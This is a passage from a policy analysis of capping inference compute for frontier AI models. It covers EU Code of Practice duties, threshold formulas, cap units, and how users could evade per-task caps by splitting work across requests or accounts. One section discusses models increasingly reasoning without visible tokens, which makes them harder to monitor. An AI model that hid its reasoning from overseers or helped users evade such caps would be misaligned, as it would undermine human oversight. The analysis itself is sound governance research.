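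Reasoning records would let auditors check whether customers use a model in the way the testers assumed. The value of these records depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which Caparelli Piochi treats as an open problem. For open-weight models, the proposal requires only that developers state the budget in the model's documentation, which doesn't prevent anyone from exceeding it.

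### What the EU code requires

The EU already has rules close to the second of these reforms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

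Companies that sign the Code recognise that their assessments should consider the computing resources they can reasonably foresee being available at inference time. They also choose points at which to run lighter tests, and may define those points by inference compute. The Code sets no minimum budget for tests and no cap on use.

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously weakened the explanation. One of the Code's examples is a significant change in the model's abilities through an "increase in inference compute". If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

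In the example, a provider that had justified the release with a test at 2.5 million tokens would very probably have to reassess the model before offering 50 million. It could also name the tested budget in its report as a condition of safety. The Code would then serve much of the purpose of a cap, since exceeding that budget would require an update. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether a change is serious enough to require one. The number also needn't be public, because providers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

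The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for improvements after the assessment, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's appendix on testing requires methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, for example by adapting the inference compute.

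These provisions show that two common criticisms are too broad. The Code explicitly addresses a later increase in inference compute, although the abstract of *The Inference Gap* describes gaps that existing frameworks "do not address". Ansari describes the EU's rules as not covering inference, which is true of the training threshold but not of the duties that apply to models above it.

### What companies report

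The evidence on company practice is thinner. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. It recorded flexible token limits in hacking tests, and some chemical and biological test results that counted a model as successful if any of five attempts succeeded. So at least some testing went beyond a single attempt at a fixed budget. But the comparison doesn't show whether the test budgets matched those in the products, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. This makes it weak evidence about the frameworks and system cards (the safety reports developers publish with a model) that companies use in December 2026.

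Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model could do at its best. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to know, but the trend they describe doesn't bind any company. Testers could derive a budget from that question, because a criminal with $1,000 and a week can buy a known number of tokens.

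Ansari found that two of the three providers examined in most detail report the results of capability tests. These reports are the companies' own accounts, not independent proof that they ran the tests as described. A cap tied to the tested budget, B, would be too high if the company overstated B.

### Adding inference to the training thresholds

Laws could instead count inference compute toward the thresholds they already use for training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for combining the two, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

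effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP runs with 10,000 times the normal inference compute, its combined exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it should perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. With 100 times the normal inference compute, the exponent is 25.4. A combined threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover the model in the first use but not the second, although its weights are the same.

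Ord expects "serious problems" with a combined threshold, mainly because whether a model was covered could change with every request. The present thresholds try to separate models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't be, so they regulate models rather than how people use them.

Ord also considers keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The rule would again apply to models themselves, but Ord objects that it would be more complex and its boundaries less clear. Officials would have to decide how much of such training counts. Since reasoning models are now the norm, the lower threshold would also apply to nearly every strong model.

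The analysis by Ruiloba Portilla casts doubt on the jump from 10^24 to 10^27 because it differs from Ord on how far inference can replace training before scores level off. Its exchange rate is about the same as Ord's. A tenfold saving in training takes a 25-fold increase in inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the inverse of Ord's 0.7. The example token counts, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply an even better rate, since their ratio is about 14. Ord also accepts that many methods reach a plateau, although companies keep finding ways to push it further out.

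A cap also regulates use, so part of Ord's objection applies to it. Someone has to measure every task instead of classifying a model once. But a cap would remove the ambiguity in a combined threshold. If the provider never allows more than 100 times the normal inference compute, the regulator can assign the model a single, fixed figure of 25.4. This works only for hosted models.

Ord takes a milder view in a revised version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Inference complicates the use of training thresholds but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. Ord suggests regulators could rely more on tests of what models can do, and that these tests should assume large inference budgets. The EU could do this under its existing law, but California's recent AI safety law would not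 allow it.

### Very large tests and no cap

The strongest alternative to a cap extends this suggestion. Testers would give the model far larger budgets than they expected customers to use, and the provider would release it without a limit if it stayed below the threshold. Nobody would have to define a task or interrupt legitimate work, and users would have no reason to split a task among accounts.

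A company that trains such models can easily afford tests at the budgets tried so far. At AISI's average of about $10 per hacking run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000, so there is little excuse for passing a model based on a test at 2.5 million tokens.

A test of this kind is convincing when the score has levelled off as tokens increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if, at the end of the tested range, a tenfold increase in tokens raises the score by less than one percentage point. All six models tested on medical questions met that standard. None of the ten tested on narrow hacking tasks did, even at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on a simulated company network were still improving at 100 million. Testers can't claim to have found the upper limit of a model's hacking ability if its score is still rising when the test ends.

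Some attackers could also spend far more than any tester. For decisions about protecting model weights, the EU code defines a threat equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A million dollars would pay for about 100,000 runs at AISI's average price. Testers would have to extrapolate from smaller budgets. Goemans and colleagues consider this more promising for inference compute than for other sources of ability, but say forecasts are not yet reliable enough to base safety decisions on.

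If a model passed a test at 50 million tokens and its score had been flat since 1 million, a cap would add little. A cap would add more if the score was still rising at 50 million, because it would stop customers from running the model with more tokens than anyone had tested.

If the model failed at 50 million, the provider could keep it off the market, train it to refuse dangerous requests or sell it with a lower cap. Unlike a lower cap, refusals don't affect a chemist or programmer with a long but harmless task. But a user who finds a way around them gets everything the model can do with the available budget. A cap would still limit that user, so a provider might reasonably want both.

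## What should be capped, in what unit and at what level?

The most workable cap would limit the total tokens that a model and its helper agents use on one task, at a level that testers set separately for each model. Caps on time, samples or agent steps are easier to evade. Any fixed number would soon go out of date because newer models can do more with the same number of tokens.

### Existing controls

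Providers already offer most of the controls a cap would need, mainly to help customers manage their costs. Anthropic's developer guide page *Effort* describes five settings, from low to max, that influence how much Claude writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because the model still thinks about hard problems at the lower settings. OpenAI offers up to seven settings, depending on the model.

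Settings such as "high" would make a poor legal limit. Anthropic calibrated them differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so "high" doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Claude Sonnet 5. If a treaty banned every setting above "high", a provider could comply by renaming its top setting.

Other controls are strict. A customer can set the maximum number of tokens that a Claude or OpenAI model may write in one response, including hidden reasoning, and the provider stops the response at that limit. Google Cloud let customers cap thinking tokens alone on Gemini models before the third generation. Google now uses levels instead, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presents as a simpler control. Levels may suit customers, but a regulator can check a token limit more easily.

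For agents that Anthropic hosts, customers can also cap the cost of a whole session. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this with a market-research agent and a cap of 10 cents. The platform adds up the cost of every agent in the session and pauses the work once the total reaches the cap. The session stopped at 12 cents because the platform lets the request that crosses the cap finish. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent completed its report for a total of $1.83. A treaty could use the same mechanism, but it would have to stop customers from raising or removing the cap.

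Overrunning a cap of several million tokens by one request would matter little, since a model such as Claude Fable 5.1 writes at most 128,000 tokens in a response. But if 50 sub-agents were all starting a response when the total reached the cap, they could write another 6.4 million tokens.

### Comparing the units

| Unit | What it measures | How to get round it | Comparable across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
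| Reasoning tokens | Thinking before an answer | Move the thinking into the answer or into more calls | Poorly |
| All tokens | Everything the model reads and writes | Use tools that do more of the work outside the model | Roughly, between similar models |
| Samples | Independent attempts | Make each attempt longer | No |
| FLOP | Arithmetic | Understate the model's size | Yes, for computation but not ability |
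| Wall-clock time | How long the work takes | Use faster chips or parallel agents | No |
| Agent steps | Model calls or tool uses | Combine many actions in one script | No |
| Money | Compute at the provider's price | Lower the price | Only while prices hold |

A cap should count everything the model writes, not just tokens labeled as reasoning, because a model can reason outside them. Google Cloud warns that two Gemini 2.5 models may still write "reasoning-style text" in their answers when the customer sets the thinking budget to zero. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort.

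Deciding how to count what the model reads is harder. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of an agent that checks a software project for security problems in three requests. The agent writes 15,000 tokens and its tools return another 4,000. Anthropic's budget counts each of these once, for a total of 19,000. But the customer's software resends the growing history with every request, so the model receives about 20,800 tokens. A rule that counted everything sent and everything written would give a total of about 35,800. A cap of 30,000 tokens would stop the agent under that rule but not under Anthropic's, and the gap between the two totals grows quickly in longer runs. Testers have to use whichever counting rule a treaty adopts.

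A sample can be a 1,000-token answer or a run of ten million tokens, so a limit of ten samples does little to limit the total number of tokens. A model can also write five different solutions in one response, which the provider would record as a single sample.

How much work a time cap allows depends on the equipment. OpenAI sells Fast and Ultrafast modes for GPT-6 Astra, so a one-hour cap would let a customer who paid for speed do more work. Twenty agents running in parallel could do 20 hours of work in that hour. Docker, whose software runs agents for developers, counts only the time agents spend working, which at least excludes waiting.

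Steps are even easier to combine. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent began with a short script listing search queries, and ten web searches followed. The log contains 11 tool calls, but they might have counted as one step under a rule based on the model's decisions.

A cap set in money can combine use of large and small models in one total. Anthropic's session cap uses public list prices even for customers with a discount, so anyone with the usage record can reproduce the figure. But a fixed cap allows more compute as prices fall. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost per unit of inference dropped by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, a $100 cap would buy ten times as much compute after 18 months. A provider could also cut its prices, or a state could subsidise them, to allow more compute under the same cap.

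### Converting tokens to FLOP

FLOP avoids some of these problems because it measures the computation itself. Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for estimating it is

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. The factor of 2 is there because the model uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Only active weights are counted because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for any one token.

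For a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 50 million tokens, the estimate is

2 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 10^19 FLOP

A chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 33,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours, to perform 10^19 FLOP, which is a millionth of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the chip would have to produce 1,500 tokens a second to sustain that rate. It would normally do this by working on many requests at once, so a single agent run would probably take much longer to use 10^19 FLOP.

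The estimate leaves out attention, the process by which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the full cost per token as approximately

2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

where N is the number of parameters and the context length is the number of tokens the model is taking into account. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000. With 100,000 tokens of context, attention costs as much as all the other arithmetic, so the simple estimate is half the true figure. With a million tokens, which is the maximum for Claude Fable 5.1, attention costs ten times as much as the rest. Developers can reduce this with more efficient designs, but an outsider wouldn't know by how much.

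For an agent, an estimate of compute based on the number of tokens can also be too high. Most of the tokens in AISI's budgets are text the agent rereads, and a provider that has stored the results of processing that text doesn't have to repeat most of the computation. An AISI run of 50 million tokens may therefore use far less than 10^19 FLOP.

A provider could understate its FLOP by reporting too few active parameters, a number that companies often keep secret. Even an accurate FLOP figure has limited value for comparing risks. Under the same FLOP cap, a model with 10 billion active parameters could use ten times as many tokens as one with 100 billion, and if well trained, it might be better at hacking.

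None of this matters much if testers set a separate cap for each model and count tokens the way the provider does. FLOP would be a more useful unit for a rule that applied to all models, such as a duty to report any task above 10^19 FLOP.

### Calls, tasks and accounts

A limit on each call is the easiest to enforce, but an agent writing 128,000 tokens per response could still produce seven million tokens in 55 calls.

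A cap on the whole task is closer to what testers measure, but the provider must know which calls belong to the task. When Anthropic hosts the agent, it can add up usage across the session. When the customer's software runs the agent, the provider can lose count more easily. Anthropic's advisory task budget shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. If the customer's software replaces older messages with a summary, Anthropic's server can no longer work out how many tokens the agent had used, and the customer has to supply the figure. Docker's budgets cover the sub-agents in a session, but restarting the server resets the count to zero. A provider under a treaty would have to keep its own permanent count.

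A daily limit on each account can be set without defining a task, but an account may belong to one person or to a large company. OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* both describe limits that apply to whole organisations. If a firm with 10,000 employees needs 100,000 tokens a day for each of them, its account needs a billion, and one employee could use most of that on a single task. A daily limit of seven million tokens would prevent this but leave each employee with 700.

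Existing rate limits are far too high to work as task caps. OpenAI allows customers in its lowest paid tier, which requires $5 of purchases, to use a million tokens a minute on its main models, and customers in its highest tier to use 40 million. At those rates, a customer could use 50 million tokens, the higher of the two budgets in AISI's time-horizon estimates, in 50 minutes at the lowest tier or 75 seconds at the highest. The customer would have to run many requests in parallel to use tokens that fast.

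Rate limits also change with commercial needs. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, noted that OpenAI had raised the entry-level limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Ansari still sees rate limits as a useful regulatory tool, because an authority could have them tightened without new infrastructure. But when Ansari checked them against 12 combinations of adversary and skill, they were adequate in two, partly adequate in four and not applicable in six.

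To prevent automated misuse, OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to limit what each user can do in a day, week or month, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. A treaty could similarly combine a strict cap on each task with a looser limit on each user, with a review for anyone who exceeds it.

### What counts as one query

In response to one user request, a coordinating agent can divide the job among 20 sub-agents, each with its own history and series of calls. If the cap applied to each agent separately, the user would get 20 times the intended amount. Anthropic's session budget avoids this by including sub-agents in the total.

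Users may not see some of the extra work a model does. OpenAI's pro mode, for example, does more work than the standard mode but returns a single answer. OpenAI bills the customer for all the tokens, but doesn't explain in its guide whether the model makes several attempts in parallel or one longer attempt. A token cap would work in either case, but a cap on samples would require the provider to disclose how the mode operates.

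One piece of reasoning can also span several requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can reuse hidden reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation, so a model that reached its cap could continue from the same point in the next request. If OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, the customer's software sends the reasoning back in encrypted form. This lets the provider connect the requests, and the provider could perhaps include a running total of the reasoning used in the encrypted record.

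A treaty could define a task as the original request and everything that follows from it, including samples, retries, sub-agents and later requests that reuse its history or reasoning. That would cover ordinary customers, who have no reason to hide that their requests are connected.

### An example of a cap

Suppose a treaty limits models to an 80% time horizon of four hours on hacking tasks. AISI's best models had horizons of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. If the horizon follows a straight line between these points on logarithmic scales, it grows as the 0.65th power of the budget, because log 7 ÷ log 20 is about 0.65. The cap would then be

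2.5 million × (4 ÷ 2)^(1/0.65) ≈ 7 million tokens

This figure is only an illustration. It rests on two rounded estimates from one set of tasks, and it assumes that each doubling of the token budget multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If each doubling instead added the same number of hours, the model would reach four hours at about 4 million tokens. Before adopting a cap of 7 million, a regulator should have testers run the model at that budget.

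The count follows AISI's rule, under which text is counted again each time the agent rereads it. An agent that added 1,000 tokens to its history with every call would reach 7 million after about 120 calls.

Testers should also give the model the same information about its budget that it will have in use. Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a job, reduce its scope or stop early if it is shown a countdown from a budget that is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. A low score might then only show that the model did not attempt the whole job, and a customer who could hide the countdown would get more out of the model than the testers did.

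A regulator could instead base the cap on normal use. Anthropic suggests that customers choosing a task budget start with the 99th percentile of their past token use per task. A legal cap at that level would interrupt only one task in a hundred, but it would not reflect what the model could do with that many tokens. That threshold would be more useful for deciding which tasks to review.

### Why a fixed cap goes out of date

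The same four-hour rule would have produced a much higher cap for a slightly weaker model. AISI also reports that a recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours at 50 million, so a regulator could have allowed that model 50 million tokens. If that cap had stayed in force for the best models, their horizon would have been 14 hours.

AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If horizons at the cap grew at that pace and the 0.65 exponent stayed the same, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds every 4.7 months to hold the horizon at four hours. After a year, the cap would be below 500,000 tokens. The agent in the example above would reach that limit after about 30 calls, so the cap would interrupt much ordinary office work and programming.

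The effort settings show a similar change. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often does better than earlier models at their second-highest setting. A customer limited to a new model's lower settings might still get more from it than from an older model with no such limit.

Better tools also weaken a cap, even if the model stays the same. If new software got twice as much work out of each token, the horizon at 7 million tokens would rise from four hours to a little over six. Some tools barely use the model at all. A hacker's agent can start a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program millions of unexpected inputs to make it crash, and leave it running overnight on the hacker's own computer. The provider would count only the few tokens the agent used to start the fuzzer and read its results.

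A treaty could deal with part of this by fixing the level of ability and the test, and letting the testers set the number of tokens. Each model would have its own cap, which would expire when the provider released a new version or significantly changed its tools.

### Reasoning without tokens

A token cap also weakens as models learn to solve more of a problem without writing out their reasoning. A model performs billions of operations to produce a single token, and some of these may be intermediate steps that never appear in its output. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that recent models can already do this without being trained specifically to. Developers have a commercial reason to encourage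 this ability, since shorter outputs cost less to produce.

Suppose one model writes 10,000 tokens to work out a step and its successor needs only 1,000. Under the same token cap, the successor can complete ten times as many steps. A FLOP cap wouldn't help if both models had the same number of active parameters, because the successor would also use about a tenth of the computation.

FLOP is a better unit than tokens if a model does more computation for each token. *Think Fast* cites research on models that run the same layers several times before they write anything. A model that ran all its layers ten times would do about ten times the computation, but the usage record would still show one token. The simple formula would also undercount the computation unless it counted each weight every time the model used it.

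Deliberately training a model to reason with filler tokens, which give it extra computation but carry no readable reasoning, may be difficult. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes an attempt with an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The model came to write some kinds of filler much more than others, but the benefit didn't last when the researchers tested it. Even if such training worked, filler would count toward a cap on all tokens.

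Hidden reasoning is mainly a problem when a regulator carries a cap over from one model to the next. If testers run the new model at its own cap, their results reflect any reasoning it can do internally.

### Legitimate heavy use

The people who need the most compute often have good reasons. In mathematics, a model may try hundreds of approaches before it finds a proof. Software verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, involves similar searches. In both fields, as in hacking, a computer can check the result, so repeated attempts and long runs are worthwhile.

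Large programming jobs would far exceed the example cap. AISI describes a test by the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. That is about 140 times the 7 million tokens in the example.

Such a cap would also hinder defenders. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for security flaws in a test copy of AISI's research platform. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. A routine review would probably have missed it, and finding it took less than £150 worth of tokens. At the price of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs on AISI's simulated network, £150 would buy about 80 million tokens. AISI expects larger budgets could uncover more flaws.

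The agent in this exercise did what a real attacker would do, so a cap strict enough to stop the attacker would probably have stopped AISI as well. AISI's staff could have split the search into smaller tasks, but an attacker could try that too.

A treaty could reduce the harm by giving vetted users a higher cap. Anthropic already restricts access by user. It describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.1 but offers it only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations that use AI to secure software. Glasswing shows that a provider can keep a list of approved users for a powerful model, but it is weaker evidence for treaty exemptions because it controls who may use the model rather than how much compute they may use on a task. States would also have to agree on whom to approve, and each might want to favour its own companies.

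Providers give larger allowances mostly to customers who spend more. An organisation that has bought a total of $500 of credit from OpenAI can spend up to $200,000 a month, compared with $500 a month in the lowest paid tier. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse, but raises them automatically as the customer builds up a history. To approve a higher cap, a reviewer would need to know who the user is and what the work is for, because a record of paid bills is a poor guide to what someone will do with 50 million tokens.

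The model would need a separate test at the higher cap. If a security firm may use 50 million tokens per task, the authorities should know that they are giving it a model with a 14-hour horizon, and require the firm to protect its account accordingly. For a mathematician, the provider could raise the cap but keep the model's refusals of hacking requests, as long as testers had checked that the refusals still worked in very long runs.

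Vetting would be hardest on small defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need long security tests as much as a bank does, but has less time to apply for permission to run them. If approval took weeks, an attacker with an uncapped model could find a flaw in the program first.

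## Can users get round a cap by splitting their work?

Users can mostly get round a per-query cap by splitting their work. Independent attempts lose nothing when spread over many requests. A long chain of reasoning loses something at each break, but experiments on reasoning with less compute suggest that the loss is small if the pieces are long enough. Limits on an account's total use over a day or a month matter more, but companies have already evaded account limits on a large scale.

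### Independent attempts

Suppose a provider used to run 500 attempts at a problem within one request, and a treaty now allows only ten per request. The user can send 50 requests instead. The attempts are independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is unchanged. The model has to process the prompt more often, but this adds little computation unless the prompt is long.

As with any repeated attempts, a user who splits the work needs a way to recognise a good answer. The user also has to compare the answers, which the provider would otherwise have done.

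Splitting work can even improve the result. On all five benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' comparison, the best of ten shorter runs beat one long run with the same total budget. A user forced by a cap to split the long run into ten would therefore have got a better result, provided they could tell which run was best.

### Cutting a long chain of reasoning

A single attempt that needs more than the cap is harder to divide, because later steps may depend on what the model worked out earlier. To continue in a new request, the user has to put whatever the model still needs into the prompt as text, and loses any progress that doesn't fit.

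Many agents already work this way when they replace old parts of their history with a summary. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) calls this compaction and reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 both use it. The agents in McFadyen and colleagues' tests used it too, so some of their results at large budgets probably already involved handovers. But models struggle to retain important information through many summaries.

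Researchers have measured this loss in work on efficiency, unrelated to caps. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so a model that reasons in short pieces can need much less compute to train and run.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deleted everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model carried on. Five chunks allowed 24,000 tokens of reasoning, 8,000 in the first and 4,000 new ones in each of the other four. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to reason for 24,000 tokens without interruption.

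The chunked model did better on three sets of competition mathematics problems and at least as well on science questions and programming. A copy trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and no way to continue did 5.5% worse than the chunked model. This is close to a direct test of a per-query cap, and splitting the work restored the ability that the model lost under the limit.

The chunked model also kept improving when the researchers let it run to 128,000 tokens, while the uninterrupted one levelled off near the length it had trained on. The chunked model needed as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 34 chunks in a row, to solve some problems. It did slightly worse with 4,000-token chunks than with 8,000-token chunks, and clearly worse with 2,000-token chunks.

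In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own summaries. It reasons for up to about 6,000 tokens, writes a summary of up to 1,000, and starts again with only the question and the latest summary. Training rewards every round if the final answer is correct, so the model learns when to stop and which facts a later round will need. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a model with 1.5 billion weights. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

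| Test | Uninterrupted reasoning | Reasoning in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 38.8% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.0% | 35.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 29.8% | 37.5% |

The version that worked in pieces wrote 39% more tokens on average, which may explain part of its lead, and each version was trained separately, so the result doesn't show that splitting up a model's reasoning makes it more capable. With a larger model of 4 billion weights, the average lead shrank to 1.6 points. Still, neither study found that splitting caused the large loss that a per-query cap would need to limit serial work.

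### Models without this training

Both teams trained their models to work in pieces. A user trying to get round a cap would have to use a hosted model as the provider supplies it, and the evidence that splitting works with such models is more mixed.

Aghajohari and colleagues tried their method on two larger open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, with no extra training and no instructions about the chunks. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3 did at least as well as it did without interruption, and GPT-OSS came close. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS solved 161 questions in chunks and 159 without them, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, both models did worse than without interruption. The researchers suspect that the text carried between chunks had become too short for the models to continue their reasoning.

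They then tested the method on crosswords, a task chosen to break it. A solver has to remember every word already in the grid, and the software may delete some of them at the next cut. Both models did about as well as usual on 7 by 7 grids but worse on 14 by 14 grids. So splitting hurts performance most when a task involves keeping track of a lot of detail that won't fit in the handover.

A cap would also cut the model off at a fixed point, possibly in the middle of an argument. Yan and colleagues tested this by interrupting their trained model every 5,000 tokens and making it summarise, which lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 50.9% to 48.4%. The drop was about the same when a different model wrote the summaries, so a user wouldn't necessarily need the same model for the whole job.

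Resuming the work was harder than summarising it. When the researchers gave the summaries to a reasoning model that had not been trained on the format, it did noticeably worse than the trained one. Summaries from the first two rounds helped it solve some extra problems, but later ones added almost nothing. That model had only 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that providers sell.

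A written summary also loses some information. As a model reads, it computes internal values for each token that reflect everything before it. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a method in which models summarise each block of their reasoning, then drop the block but keep the internal values for the summary. Recomputing those values from the summary alone lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 15 percentage points. A user who pastes a summary into a new request is in much the same position, because the model has to recompute the values from the text. The figure may overstate the loss for other models, since these had learned to rely on the extra information in the values they kept.

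Many hosted models hide their reasoning, which is another obstacle to splitting work. The method in *The Markovian Thinker* copies the last few thousand reasoning tokens word for word, which a user can't do if the provider hides them. That user can carry over only what the model puts in its answer, so the experiments with summaries are the better guide to how well splitting would work.

All these experiments split work into pieces of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, whereas the caps discussed in earlier sections run to millions. Within each experiment, splitting work into longer pieces reduced performance less, so a cap of a million tokens per request should reduce it even less. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a frontier model, with a task of tens of millions of tokens cut into pieces of a million. Another reason to expect small losses for agents is that much of their progress consists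 of files, test results and notes on the user's own computer, which remain after a request ends.

### A million small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of splitting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. Reasoning models that attempt the whole puzzle at once tend to fail beyond five or six disks.

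Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for every move. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the disks' current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The software requested the same move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes. It threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because long responses were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

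If the model gets a step right with probability p, and the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the correct answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a model that answered only once per move would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of an error at any one move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing without a mistake to 99.9%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system still completed the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers.

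The lead in votes that an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task slightly more than doubles the computation required. Giving each call more moves to make requires much more computation, because long sequences rarely match exactly from one attempt to the next and the votes are spread across many answers. Splitting this task into small pieces was therefore an advantage, and a cap of 1,000 output tokens per request would not have interfered with the experiment.

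The result doesn't easily generalize to other long tasks. The researchers supplied the strategy because they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan rather than find one. The puzzle's whole state also fit in a few lines of text. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a program has no list of correct steps to follow and may not know which observations will matter later.

### An example with 34 requests

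Take a team that wants to prove that a large program meets its specification. The job needs 30 million tokens and the cap is one million per request. Suppose a tenth of each request goes on handover, meaning reading the last summary and writing the next. That leaves 900,000 tokens for the proof:

30,000,000 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 33.3

So 34 requests are enough. Together they use about 33.4 million tokens, 11% more than the uninterrupted job.

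A tenth is a fairly generous allowance for summaries. The experiments with very short pieces spent a larger share. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), for instance, uses reasoning windows of 4,096 tokens and allows 512, or an eighth, for each summary. But a summary doesn't have to grow in proportion to the request. A tenth of a million tokens is 100,000, or about 250 textbook pages at the rate Aghajohari and colleagues give, and few projects need notes that long.

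Now suppose that each account may send five requests a day. The job's 34 requests would then take one account seven days, or seven accounts one day. Each request has to wait for the one before it, but seven accounts could still finish in a day, because all 34 requests would take about seven hours at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardened network.

The daily account limit restricts users more than the per-request cap does. It allows five requests of a million tokens each, or five million tokens a day. If the regulator kept that daily total but abolished the per-request cap, the job would take six account-days instead of seven. If the regulator kept the cap but abolished the daily limit, a single account could finish the job in seven hours.

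This conclusion holds even if splitting is inefficient. If the model lost so much at each handover that it had to do twice as much work, the task would take 67 requests, or 14 account-days, so one user with one account could still finish in two weeks.

A limit on the number of requests does stop very fine splitting. The Towers of Hanoi experiment needed at least three votes for each move, which meant more than three million calls. At five calls a day, that would take about 629,000 account-days. But real limits are much looser. Ansari found a limit of 50 requests a minute on Anthropic's lowest paid tier, so a user could send all 34 without reaching it.

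### False accounts

A daily limit works only if users can't easily get more accounts. The best evidence on this comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distil Claude without permission, and doesn't sell Claude in China.

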